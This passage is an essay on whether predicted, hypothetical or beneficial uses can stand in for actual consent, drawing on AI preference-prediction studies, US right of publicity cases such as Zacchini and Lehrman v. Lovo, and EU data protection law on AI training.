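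Other tests have been less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave language models people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the models' answers with those of the same people in 19 new studies. The models scored 74.8% for accuracy, against 74.6% when they had only 14 demographic facts about each person. The average correlation between a person's answers and the model's was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

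Accuracy can be high even when the correlation is this weak because most people give fairly similar answers to many questions. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, therefore subtracted the average answer to each question. More than half of the remaining variation was stable, meaning it reappeared when the same people answered the same questions again. Most of this stable variation was people's particular views on particular questions. The model recovered only about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

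Differences between the two studies could help explain why these findings diverge from Park's. Ahn and colleagues found that the model did far better on questions about support for policies than on the rest, and Park's survey consisted largely of social and political questions. Park and colleagues also used a newer model and two-hour interviews. So a model may predict someone's political views well and still predict poorly whether she would rent out her voice.

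### The argument from accurate prediction

One practical problem with hypothetical consent is that nobody knows what the person would have said. A predictor seems to supply the missing fact. As *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out, deciding as an incapacitated patient would have decided involves a factual question about what she would have chosen and a moral claim that this is the right thing to do. The argument from prediction combines them:

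1. If nobody can ask a person, others may do what she would have chosen.
2. An accurate enough model shows what she would have chosen.
3. Therefore, if nobody can ask her, others may act on the model's prediction.

More accurate models support only the second premise. The first is plausible for an unconscious patient because she can't make the decision herself, but the decision can still fit her commitments, which Enoch calls nonalienation. A developer who wants to use a healthy person's voice needs a different first premise, that a prediction can replace her consent when she could be asked but hasn't been. Greater accuracy doesn't make that premise more plausible.

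It is also unclear what the model should predict. Developers of a resuscitation predictor, writing on a BMJ blog, wondered whether to train it on the instructions patients had in their records, the ones they would have wanted, or the ones they would have agreed on with a doctor. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* instead favours predicting the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values. It argues, for example, that doctors should not withhold an intravenous drug from a patient just because his fear of needles would have led him to refuse it.

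This may be good medicine, and it agrees with Enoch's view of the unconscious patient who fears needles. But such a predictor would sometimes recommend treatment the patient would have refused, so its output is not a prediction of consent. Existing tests also don't show that a model can serve as this kind of predictor, because they compare its predictions with what people say they would choose.

### Accuracy and authority

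Dworkin's objection to hypothetical consent applies even to a perfect prediction. If a pollster could predict every citizen's vote without error, the electoral commission would still have to hold the election.

Proponents of AI prediction mostly present it as a source of information for a human surrogate, who remains responsible for the decision. This arrangement is a good one in medicine, where somebody has to decide and the alternative is often a relative's guess. But proponents who accept it also concede that permission comes from the surrogate and not from the model, which is the point that matters most for AI developers.

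Critics reply that a tired relative may find it hard to resist a definite answer from a machine. Proponents suggest that families should be counselled about how the predictor works and be free to ignore it unless the patient wanted it used. Relatives seem unlikely to give up control. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make treatment decisions.

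Patients may also care who decides. *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) found that patients wanted treatment that matched their preferences, but also wanted to involve their families and avoid burdening them. No single goal had a clear majority. A patient who would rather have her husband decide, even if he gets it wrong, would have reason to complain if doctors followed an accurate model's prediction over his objections.

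### Matching choices without sharing reasons

Some critics argue that respecting a patient requires acting on her own reasons, and that a model can match her choices without understanding her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If a son reports that his mother told him last month she would refuse a ventilator, doctors don't ignore him just because he never learned why she would refuse.

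That seems right, though the son is repeating something she actually said. A model usually has to extend her past choices to a new situation, where her reasons for those choices matter more. Suppose a narrator accepted every job for ten years because she was paying off a mortgage, and she has just made the last payment. A model trained on her contracts might still predict that she will accept the next job.

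Proponents suggest that the model could also give reasons for its prediction that people could check. It might cite an email in which a patient wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live unable to communicate. The email would be valuable evidence even if it had not led the model to its prediction. But a relative convinced by the email would be relying on the patient's words, and the model would have served mainly as a search tool.

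### Errors about unusual people

A model is likely to make more mistakes about people who differ from the majority. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models people's social media posts and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as those people. The models predicted middling scores more accurately than extreme ones, which they often placed too close to the centre.

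Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If 900 of 1,000 people would license their voices and 100 would not, a model that predicts yes for everyone is right 90% of the time but wrong about every person who would refuse. A second model that correctly identifies 35 refusers but mistakes 45 willing people for refusers is right 89% of the time. A company that chose between them by accuracy would pick the first, although the second would protect 35 people from unwanted use.

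Earp and colleagues reply that a personalised model, unlike one based on demographics, doesn't depend on the patient resembling other people. They add that if it falls back on common opinions from its original training, engineers can adjust the fine-tuning to give her own data more weight. Park and colleagues' results give some support to this reply. Their model with interviews and surveys matched the person's answers 73% of the time and a generic simulation's answers 64% of the time, whereas the version with only demographic facts was closer to the generic simulation than to the person. But Ahn and colleagues found that two models captured less of what was particular to each person after other researchers had fine-tuned them on many people's survey answers.

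### Using personal data to predict consent to using personal data

A personalised AI predictor needs a person's data, such as their emails or medical records, to predict what they would consent to. Using that data may itself require their consent. The prediction can't supply that consent, because someone has to use the data to make the prediction.

The statistical predictor largely avoids this problem, since its survey respondents volunteer and a hospital already knows its patient's age. For the personalised version, Earp and colleagues would ideally ask patients for permission in advance. If nobody asked, they list several options, including getting a relative's permission, using only public information, going ahead without consent and not going ahead. In 2024 they took no position on which was right. By 2026, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* was recommending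 that hospitals at first use the tool only with explicit consent for each type of data, from the patient or someone entitled to act for her. It adds that a hospital could run the model on its own computers, so that no outside company sees her letters.

This avoids the circularity because the process starts from actual consent, but it leaves a developer who hoped to avoid asking with little reason to use the model. If a company can contact someone to request her emails for a model of her wishes, it can ask for her voice in the same message. Using only public material would avoid the request for emails, but people often present a polished version of themselves in public. A presenter's cheerful broadcasts may show little about which offers she turned down.

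### When the person can answer for herself

Rid and Wendler start from the right of competent patients to make their own treatment decisions, and propose using the predictor only for people who can no longer make them. The retired presenter is still able to decide, so the app company doesn't have that reason to consult a model.

Researchers test predictors by asking competent people what they would choose and comparing their answers with the predictions. The company could test its prediction about the presenter the same way, by sending her the offer, but once she answered, it would no longer need the prediction. If the company doesn't ask her because she might refuse, it is not very confident in the model.

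The company would also choose the model. Sharadin observes in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* that designers must decide which information a predictor uses and how much weight to give each item, and that several models may be equally reasonable. In a hospital, the people choosing between them are supposed to act for the patient. If a company tries three reasonable models and two predict that the presenter would refuse, it has an obvious motive to choose the third, which predicts agreement.

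People also change their minds. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. The company can ask the presenter whether she still holds her 1998 view, whereas doctors can't ask an unconscious patient whether her preferences have changed.

Predictions are still useful when people can speak for themselves. A developer could use them to decide whom to approach, or to exclude people who would probably object from a training set. A model could also draft a person's instructions. In medicine, some commentators have suggested that a predictor could fill in an advance directive for a patient to correct and approve while she is still competent. Similarly, a model could draft a licence that permits audiobooks and excludes advertising, and a narrator who corrected and approved it would be giving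 actual consent.

The medical model fits best when the person has lost the capacity to decide. Suppose a narrator with two chapters of a novel left to record has a stroke that leaves her unable to understand a contract. The publisher asks her husband whether it may finish the book with a clone of her voice. If he has legal authority to decide, a predictor might help him, perhaps by finding an old email in which she complained about a clone of a colleague's voice, but he would still have to make the decision himself.

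## The right of publicity and the argument that exposure is payment

If a company clones a person's voice without asking, she can sue it in much of the United States for violating her right of publicity. The company may reply that it has already paid her in exposure. American judges have considered versions of this argument since 1902, and have given it more weight in deciding how much a person can recover than whether she has a claim.

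### Whose benefit counts

In *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), a complaint against the owner of the writing tool Grammarly, the journalist Julia Angwin lists the elements of the claim under California's common law, the part of the law that judges have developed. The plaintiff has to show that:

1. the defendant used her identity;
2. the defendant appropriated her name or likeness to its own advantage;
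3. she did not consent;
4. she suffered an injury.

Only the second element mentions a benefit, and it is the defendant's. If the app company told a court that the retired presenter's voice had brought in thousands of subscribers and revived her reputation, the subscribers would help her prove that element, but none of the elements makes her revived reputation a defence.

The company has the best chance of contesting the fourth element, injury, because it could argue that a person who gained overall was not injured. Angwin's complaint treats the missing fee and the loss of control over one's name as injuries in themselves. If a court accepts that, the presenter was injured when the app went on sale, whatever happened to her reputation afterwards.

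California and New York also have statutes. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without prior consent. Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law apply to anyone who uses a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without prior written consent. Neither statute has an exception for uses that benefit the person. Angwin, quoted in LegalReader, counts at least 25 states with similar laws, though the details vary.

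New York requires written consent, which rules out most substitutes for actual consent. Presumed, hypothetical and predicted consent involve nothing in writing from the person, and even a yes over the telephone is not enough. The company must also get the written consent before it uses the likeness, so the presenter's later approval can't make the earlier use lawful. She may decide not to sue, or may sign a release in exchange for the $20,000, but the release would settle a claim she already has.

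### Flattery in 1902 and 1905

The New York statute grew out of a dispute over flour advertisements. Abigail Roberson's portrait appeared without her consent on about 25,000 advertisements for Franklin Mills flour, under the words "Flour of the Family". They hung in shops, warehouses and saloons, and she said that the jeers of people who recognised her had made her ill. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (1902), Chief Judge Parker remarked that the portrait was a good likeness and that others "would have appreciated the compliment to their beauty".

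Roberson lost by four votes to three because the majority could find no precedent for a right of privacy and feared that recognising one would bring a flood of absurd lawsuits. The majority did not base its decision on the idea that using her picture was a compliment. Parker added that the legislature could stop advertisers from using people's pictures without consent. According to Meyerowitz Communications, New York's legislature soon acted, and the privacy right it created still exists.

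Three years later, in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905), the Supreme Court of Georgia recognised such a right without a statute. Paolo Pavesich was an artist whose photograph appeared in a newspaper advertisement for life insurance. He looked healthy, and beside him was a sickly, badly dressed man who had supposedly failed to buy a policy. The text under Pavesich's picture quoted him as saying that his family was protected and that he was drawing an annual dividend. He had never held a policy with the company.

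A stranger would have taken Pavesich for a prudent and prosperous man. The judges did not ask whether this did him any good. They held unanimously that he could recover for the violation of his privacy without proving "special damage", meaning a particular loss such as a cancelled commission. His form and features were his own, they reasoned, and the insurer had no more authority to display them in an advertisement than to make him stand on exhibition. (He could also sue for libel, because friends who knew he had no policy might think he had lied for money.)

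The opinion relies heavily on liberty. Some people want a public life, others want seclusion, and others want publicity in some matters and privacy in the rest. The judges held that neither another individual nor the public may arbitrarily take that choice away. This reasoning is close to Enoch's idea of sovereignty, and it explains why a flattering picture doesn't help the advertiser's case. It also led the court to hold that someone who gives up privacy for one purpose, or to one person, has not given it up for every purpose and to everybody.

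### The football player on the beer calendar

Davey O'Brien was perhaps the most publicised American football player of 1938. The following year, a distributor of Pabst beer ordered 35,000 calendars that listed the season's fixtures and had O'Brien's photograph at the top, near a bottle and a glass of beer. O'Brien belonged to an organisation that campaigned against drinking by young people. He had turned down a New York brewer's offer of $400 for an endorsement, and he testified that the calendar humiliated him.

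O'Brien lost his case, *O'Brien v. Pabst Sales Co* (1941). Judge Hutcheson wrote that O'Brien was not a private person and had received only the publicity "which he had been constantly seeking and receiving". Of all the remarks in these early cases, this one most helps a defendant who argues that a famous person can't object to more fame.

Even so, the majority did not hold that the exposure had paid him. It also relied on permission, because O'Brien had posed for many publicity pictures and his university's publicity office had sent out some 800 of them with his general approval. These included the picture in the calendar, for which the printer paid a dollar. The judges found nothing in the calendar that falsely presented him as a beer drinker or as endorsing the product, and he offered no evidence of financial loss.

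The remark about publicity is still a poor argument. O'Brien had sought attention for his football, and the printer's letter to the university asked for a picture for a football schedule without mentioning beer. The publicity director testified that he had never knowingly supplied pictures for commercial advertising without O'Brien's consent. Under the Georgia court's rule about scope, permission to publicise a player would not have covered the calendar. The presenter also spent a career seeking listeners, but for her own programmes.

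Because O'Brien had sued over the injury to himself, the majority expressed no view on whether he could have claimed the value of his picture to the brewer. Judge Holmes, dissenting, would have let him recover that value. He wrote that advertisers customarily pay famous people for the use of their pictures, and that the court's decision would let advertisers use any star's popularity without payment to sell any lawful product.

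Holmes's remedy suits a player who would have sold at the right price, but O'Brien would not have sold to a brewer at any price. In Enoch's terms, using him on the calendar overrode his final say and also went against one of his own commitments. Some scholars defend the right of publicity on this ground. *Right of Publicity* (Beebe, 2015) describes their view that people have a right to define themselves, so a sportsman who opposes alcohol should not have to see his identity used to promote it. It then cites O'Brien's defeat as a case that went the other way.

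Later judges have avoided applying the decision. *Kimbrough v. Coca-Cola/USA* distinguishes it and quotes a New Jersey court's view that it is unfair to let someone exploit another person's name merely because that person's accomplishments have had a lot of publicity.

### Exposure as something people sell

The phrase "right of publicity" comes from a dispute between two chewing gum companies. Haelan Laboratories had paid baseball players for the exclusive right to use their photographs with its gum. Topps persuaded some of the same players to sign with it too. Topps argued that a player's only legal interest in his picture was a right not to have publication hurt his feelings. On that view, his contract with Haelan was just a promise not to sue, and Haelan had acquired nothing that Topps could infringe.

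Judge Jerome Frank rejected this for the majority in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953). He wrote that a player also has a right in the publicity value of his photograph and can grant it exclusively to one company. He added that many actors and ballplayers are not hurt when their faces appear in advertisements, but "would feel sorely deprived if they no longer received money" for allowing it.

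This is a problem for anyone who offers exposure as payment, because the use of a well-known person's face or voice is what an advertiser buys. An advertiser who takes it and offers her the resulting publicity in return is like a customer who takes a loaf and offers to recommend the bakery. The recommendation may bring in trade. Some bakers would accept that exchange, and an unknown actor may work for nothing in order to be seen, but in both cases the person has agreed to it.

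Frank added that the right would usually earn people nothing unless they could exclude other advertisers. Favourable publicity can therefore cost its subject money. Suppose the clone makes the presenter better known, but another app that would have paid her well for exclusive use of her voice loses interest because the voice is now available elsewhere.

### The human cannonball and footnote 12

Hugo Zacchini performed a 15-second act in which he was shot from a cannon into a net about 200 feet away. At an Ohio county fair in 1972, he saw a freelance reporter with a camera and asked him not to film the act. The reporter complied, but he returned the next day on a television producer's instructions and filmed all of it. The station showed the film on that night's news and told viewers that they needed to see the act in person to appreciate it. The broadcast was excellent free advertising for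 Zacchini, but he sued for $25,000.

In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that freedom of the press did not prevent a state from requiring a broadcaster to compensate a performer for showing his entire act without consent. The majority reasoned that people who can watch the act free at home will be less willing to pay to see it, and that performers need some assurance of reward before they invest in an act. The majority also quoted the legal scholar Harry Kalven, who thought that no social purpose was served by letting a defendant "get free some aspect of the plaintiff" for which the defendant would normally pay.

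The majority addressed the exposure argument in footnote 12, accepting that the broadcast might have increased the value of the performance by making people keener to see it live. If so, Zacchini would be unable to prove damages "and thus would not recover". Suppose, with invented figures, that fairs had been paying him $1,000 a week. He could claim the $2,000 he lost if the broadcast reduced his fee to $800 for ten weeks, but nothing if it raised his fee to $1,200 and he gained $2,000 over the same period.

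The footnote is unremarkable as a statement about compensation, because courts can't compensate a loss that never happened. It supports the view that benefit replaces consent much less well. Zacchini had asked only for damages and had not tried to stop the broadcast, so if it had increased his income, he would have had nothing to recover. The majority didn't suggest that a station could ignore his request not to film if it was confident of boosting his career. The majority was also only speculating that the broadcast might have helped him, since Zacchini alleged that it had harmed him.

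Justice Powell, dissenting, noticed a tension in the majority's reasoning. If the right exists to stop unjust enrichment, the natural measure of damages is the defendant's gain, but the footnote considers only the plaintiff's loss. Even if the performer's bookings go up, the station has still taken for free something it would normally pay for.

The retired presenter would do badly under footnote 12, because she would receive nothing if a court could award only lost earnings. What she could recover therefore depends largely on which other remedies she can ask for.

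### What exposure can reduce

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, has a general rule for wrongs that also benefit their victims. Under section 920, the benefit reduces the damages only if it went to the same interest the wrong harmed, and only as far as is fair. In one illustration, a man wrongfully imprisoned for two weeks earns large sums by selling his story to newspapers. The person who imprisoned him can't use those earnings to reduce the damages for pain and humiliation.

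The presenter's new speaking fees are therefore irrelevant if she claims for distress at hearing her voice read publications she despises, but the company can point to them if she claims for lost income. The two sides can still dispute how to describe the interest. The company will say that publicity rights protect money, so any money she gained should count. She will say that they protect control over her voice, which publicity does not restore.

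Courts have sometimes treated a person's commercial and emotional interests separately. After the snack company Frito-Lay used an imitator of the singer Tom Waits in a radio advertisement, a jury awarded him $100,000 for the value of his services, $75,000 for harm to his goodwill and future publicity value, and $200,000 for injury to his peace, happiness and feelings. It added $2 million in punitive damages for the misappropriation of his voice, and a federal appeals court upheld these awards in 1992. Evidence that the advertisement had won Waits new listeners might have reduced the award for goodwill and publicity value, but it would have had little bearing on the award for his feelings.

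California's statute offers remedies that don't depend on the plaintiff's loss. A successful plaintiff receives her actual damages or $750, whichever is greater. She can also recover the defendant's profits from the use, apart from any already counted in her damages. To establish those profits, she has to prove only the defendant's gross revenue, and the defendant has to prove its expenses. The $750 is trivial for a company, but it means that the company owes money for a use without consent even when the person can't prove a financial loss.

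Suppose the presenter could have negotiated a $60,000 licence. Her revived fame brings her $50,000 in speaking fees, a jury values her distress at $15,000, and the company makes a $200,000 profit from her voice. Before any credit for the $20,000 cheque, the possible remedies come out as follows:

| Remedy | Effect of her new fame | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings only | Removes the claim | $0 |
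| Unpaid licence fee | Disputed | $60,000, or $10,000 after subtracting speaking fees |
| Distress | None | $15,000 |
| The company's profits | None | $200,000 |
| California's minimum, if she proves no actual damages | None | $750 |
| Injunction | None | The company must withdraw the voice |

These amounts are alternatives or overlap in places, so she could not simply add them up.

The same-interest rule seems to favour the company on the licence fee, because the missing fee and the speaking fees are both money. But if the company had asked and she had agreed, she would have received both the $60,000 and the fame. The fame came from the use of her voice, which a licence would also have allowed, not from the company's failure to ask. Subtracting the value of that fame from the fee would let the company pay her with something she would have received anyway. This seems to be the best answer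 to the claim that exposure is payment, and it holds even when the exposure is valuable.

An injunction, a court order to stop the use, also gives the presenter back some of the control she lost. New York's statute allows one, along with damages for injuries and, if the use was knowing, exemplary damages meant to punish. She need not seek an injunction if she enjoys the attention, but if she is tired of it, the company can't keep selling the voice by arguing that the exposure benefits her. A company can withdraw a cloned voice, but no court could undo the ear operation in *Mohr v. Williams*, and the damages after that case depended on how the operation turned out.

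### The voices called Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. According to their complaint, anonymous clients approached them through Fiverr, a website for freelance work. Lehrman's client told him the recordings were for internal, academic research only. Sage's client told her that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements and that nobody outside would hear them. Both actors asked for and received assurances about how the clients would use their recordings. The clients paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400.

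The clients turned out to be an employee and a co-founder of Lovo, which sells a text-to-speech service. The actors allege that Lovo cloned their voices and offered them to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". They found out when they heard a podcast with an artificial voice that sounded identical to Lehrman's. He believes Kyle Snow was the software's default voice, so it may have been used in thousands of projects.

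In July 2025, Judge Oetken dismissed most of the actors' federal trademark and copyright claims in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), but he allowed their claims under New York's written-consent statute, for breach of contract, and under the state's consumer protection law to go ahead. Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he had to assume that the actors' allegations were true and did not decide whether they were.

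Lovo had told the actors' lawyers that its use was "fully permissioned". This claim depends on what the actors actually consented to, and the messages on Fiverr are a serious obstacle to it. Lovo also wrote that the two voices were unpopular and their sales negligible. Low sales may limit the profits the actors can recover, but New York's statute applies to uses for trade whether or not they are profitable.

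The argument that exposure is payment would be especially weak here. Lovo advertised the upbeat tone of "Kyle Snow," its name for the copy of Lehrman's voice. Customers who loved the voice had no way of learning that it was his, so it could not build his reputation. The copy also competed with him, since Lovo promoted its service as a way to save money on voice-overs.

A federal trademark claim of false association depends on whether the public is likely to be confused about who made or endorsed a product. Oetken saw no reason to exclude voices from such claims altogether, but he accepted that a completely anonymous person could not bring one, because consumers would not think that a stranger was endorsing anything. New York's statute protects any living person, which matters because unknown people are the most likely to be told that they should be grateful for the exposure.

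### Grammarly's experts

In August 2025 Grammarly introduced a feature called Expert Review for paying customers. According to Angwin's complaint, when a user submitted a piece of writing, the software displayed a message that it was "finding experts" to review it. It then showed short comments beside particular passages, each under a real person's name. A comment under Angwin's name might advise the user to lead with a personal stake or to sharpen the opening. Clicking on it opened a longer suggestion, which the software described as "inspired" by her. Other names included the novelist Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson.

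None of these comments came from the people named. The complaint alleges that the software used Angwin's published work to infer what she would advise, and that the company never told her or hundreds of others that it was using their names. She learned of it from an article by another journalist, Casey Newton, on March 9, 2026, and sued two days later. The complaint brings claims under California's common law and the statutes of both states, with unjust enrichment as an alternative. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John G. Koeltl in the federal court in Manhattan.

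Superhuman, which owns Grammarly, has switched off the Expert Review feature. According to AllMind AI's *Grammarly Is Facing a Class Action Lawsuit Over Its AI ‘Expert Review’*, its chief executive calls the claims "without merit" and plans to defend the case. The company has also cited "benefit to both users and experts".

The benefit to users doesn't help Superhuman's case. If customers paid $12 a month partly for advice under famous names, the company used those names to its own advantage, which is one of the things Angwin has to prove. The experts could benefit from exposure, since Grammarly says that 40 million people use its products each day, and a student who liked a comment might buy one of Angwin's books. But the student might also follow the advice, get a bad mark and blame her. Angwin says she may disagree entirely with advice that carried her name, and much of it was generic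 enough to come from any writing manual. She is also known for investigating technology companies' use of personal data, so she had particular reason to object to this use of hers.

In practice, it would also be much harder for a court to establish whether the writers benefited than whether the company asked them. Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name appeared in Expert Review without their consent. If benefit were a defence, the court would have to work out whether each of several hundred writers had sold more books, and then whether the feature was the cause.

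Superhuman might do better to argue that it was only crediting its sources. A teacher may tell a class how George Orwell would have cut a sentence, and a textbook may set out Angwin's reporting methods under her name without her permission. But Grammarly sold comments that looked like the experts' own reviews of a customer's work. Even if the defence succeeded, it would be because people are free to discuss someone else's ideas, whether or not that person benefits.

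### Laws written for digital replicas

Legislators have begun to write rules specifically for digital replicas. None of the main American and Danish measures includes a defence that the replica benefited the person copied.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses, and it covers simulations as well as recordings. Anyone who uses a person's voice commercially needs their prior consent. The act also makes people liable for supplying software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised copies. If an unauthorised voice clone returned a forgotten country singer to the charts, its maker could cite this benefit when a court assessed her losses, but she could still claim the maker's profits and ask for an injunction.

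California has gone further and made some contract terms unenforceable even when the performer agreed to them. Since January 2025, this has applied to a term that lets an employer replace a performer's work with a digital replica, if the term lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer. A voice actor who took $1,200 and signed away every future use of her voice might therefore be able to escape the term. A separate law requires consent from the rights holder to use a digital replica of a dead performer, and sets minimum damages of $10,000.

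New York has a similar rule for performers' contracts. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul also signed a law requiring consent from heirs or executors for commercial use of a dead performer's likeness.

The NO FAKES bill, which members of the US Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a national right to control digital replicas of their own voice and appearance. A living person could license a replica for at most ten years at a time, in a signed document that described the intended uses. Labelling a replica as unauthorised or AI-generated would not be a defence. The person copied could claim a fixed sum for each work instead of proving a loss, which would largely remove the problem in Zacchini's footnote.

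The bill does give a person's silence some legal effect. An online platform that hosts replicas made by its users could avoid liability by removing them once the person complains, so a replica may stay up until she notices it and objects. The rule exists because a platform can't check every upload, and it would apply whether the replica helps or harms her.

In 2025 the Danish government proposed amending copyright law to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Unlike the older American laws, it would not require a commercial purpose, so it could apply to someone who posted a flattering imitation of a neighbour for fun.

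### News, satire and biography

Many uses of a person's name or likeness need no permission, even if the person objects. The newspapers that wrote about the presenter's revived career could name her and print her photograph without asking. In Zacchini's case, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the press could report his appearance at the fair and describe his act. Rosenthal and Werbin explain that courts have read similar exceptions into New York's statute for news reporting, matters of public interest, art, film, theatre and parody.

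These exceptions protect free expression and apply whether or not the subject benefits. A satirist may publish a sketch that helps end a politician's career, but a brewer may not put the same politician in an advertisement without his consent, even one that makes him look brave and handsome. If benefit were the test, the law would allow the advertisement and forbid the sketch.

The actress Olivia de Havilland sued the producers of a television drama in which another actress played her, complaining in part that nobody had asked her permission. In 2018 a California appeals court held that the producers did not need it. The judges wrote that people portrayed in such works do not own history and have no right to approve or veto how a creator portrays them. The producers would have been free to make the drama even if it had damaged her reputation, as long as they did not defame her.

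Free expression can be hard to separate from trade, because newspapers, broadcasters and film studios also want to make money. New York's courts decided early on that selling a newspaper for profit does not turn every story in it into a use "for purposes of trade". In Zacchini's case, the majority looked at how much of the performance the station had taken, and objected that it had shown the entire act. Powell would have looked at how the station used the film, and protected the broadcast because the film was part of an ordinary news programme. Neither approach depends on whether the broadcast increased ticket sales.

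The laws on digital replicas contain similar exceptions. Tennessee's law exempts news, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody as far as the Constitution protects them, and the Danish proposal also exempts satire and parody. The NO FAKES bill would allow replicas in documentaries and biographical works, unless a replica gave the false impression of being an authentic recording.

Using the presenter's voice to read news articles reports nothing about her, because the articles are about other people and events. This weakens any attempt by the app company to rely on the news exception. Documentary makers covering her career would have a much better case for imitating her, particularly if they told viewers which parts were artificial. A comedian could also mock her delivery without her permission, and she would probably have no claim even if the sketch deeply upset her.

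## Data protection law and the uses it allows without consent

The right of publicity mostly restricts people who sell or advertise things. Data protection law in the European Union also applies to hospitals, employers, charities and AI developers, and it depends much less on consent. Under the GDPR, an organisation may use personal data if it has at least one of six legal grounds: the person's consent, a contract with her, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the organisation or somebody else. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators agree on how to interpret the law, notes in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that none of these grounds ranks above the others.

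An organisation that relies on a legal ground other than consent doesn't have to claim that people agreed. A shop that keeps sales records for the tax authorities can point to its legal obligation, and a company can argue that a use is lawful partly because it helps the people concerned.

### Consent and vital interests

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or some other clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Presumed, hypothetical and predicted consent therefore don't meet the definition.

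The vital interests ground comes closest to allowing benefit to replace consent, but it covers only interests essential to someone's life. An ambulance crew can rely on it to open an unconscious man's medical record. For health data, the person must also be physically or legally incapable of consenting, much as in the Canadian rule on emergency treatment. If every improvement in health or safety counted as vital, the makers of sleep trackers and diet apps could rely on this ground too.

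In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could rely on the "vital interests" ground to process its users' data. The court held that a commercial social network cannot use this ground in a purely abstract and preventive way, just because somebody's life may be at risk among so many users.

### The legitimate interests test

Most developers who train AI without consent rely on legitimate interests instead. The EDPB describes three conditions, all of which the organisation must meet:

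1. It, or someone else, has a legitimate interest in the use. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative.
2. The use is necessary for that interest, meaning that it would serve the interest and no less intrusive method would do.
3. The interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned do not override that interest.

The first condition is easy to meet. The EDPB's examples of purposes that meet it include developing a conversational assistant and detecting fraud. The second is harder, because a company fails it if a model that uses no personal data could achieve the same purpose.

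Benefit to the person matters under the third condition. The EDPB lists the interests that a use of AI might affect, including people's finances, access to services or better healthcare, and control over their own data. If the use benefits them, a regulator may count that in the organisation's favour. Benefit can therefore help make a use lawful in the first place, which it could not do in publicity law. But the regulator must also consider everything else, including the person's loss of control over their data.

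People's reasonable expectations also matter. The EDPB says that a company doesn't satisfy this part of the test merely by mentioning AI training in its privacy policy. Regulators should ask whether people published the data themselves, whether they have any relationship with the company, and whether they know the data is online.

Suppose the retired presenter and the app company were both in France. Whether the company needed her recordings would depend on how it described its purpose. An app that reads articles aloud can use any pleasant voice, including a consenting actor's, so the company would have to say that it wanted a famous one. The $20,000 would then count in its favour. So would any revival of her reputation, but only if the company could predict it, because it should carry out the assessment before it starts. The company would still probably lose, because she has no relationship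 with it and could not have expected, when she made the broadcasts, that anyone would turn them into software.

### The right to object

A person whose data an organisation uses on this ground may object for reasons relating to her particular situation. The organisation must then stop using the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. If the data is used for direct marketing, she can object without giving a reason, and the organisation must always stop using it for that purpose.

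An objection changes what the company has to prove. If the presenter's interests and the company's are evenly balanced, hers do not override the company's, so it may start using her voice. Once she objects, the company needs grounds that override her interests, so an even balance is no longer enough. She could say that she retired because she was tired of hearing herself, and the company would struggle to show a compelling need for her voice in particular.

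In practice, this works like an opt-out rule, although the law does not treat her silence as consent. Like an opt-out donor register, it protects people poorly if they don't know about it, and an objection may come too late once a model is finished. The EDPB therefore suggests that developers wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, and offer an unconditional opt-out beforehand. Where the law does not already require these measures, taking them can strengthen a developer's case in the balancing test.

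### Meta's training data and the Cologne court

In May 2025 a German court applied the test to Meta's announced plan to train its AI, from 27 May, on the public posts, comments and photographs of adults who used Facebook and Instagram in the EU. Users had about six weeks to make their posts private or object. A consumer organisation asked for an urgent injunction because it feared that data would be difficult to retrieve once it had gone into the AI, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*.

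The Cologne Higher Regional Court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional habits, and it saw no reliable alternative that needed less data. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued ruling*, the court's assessment was in line with that of the Irish and Hamburg regulators, who thought such training could be legal under certain conditions.

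The judges thought users could have foreseen the training only for material they posted from 26 June 2024, the date Meta had first planned to start. Meta postponed the training after regulators raised concerns. The court allowed it to use older posts mainly because their owners could still object. The right to object doesn't protect someone who appears in a friend's public photograph, because only the friend can withdraw the photograph or object to its use. The judges admitted this gap but thought the intrusion slight, since the material was already public, Meta had removed some identifying details, and a single item was unlikely to reappear in the model's answers.

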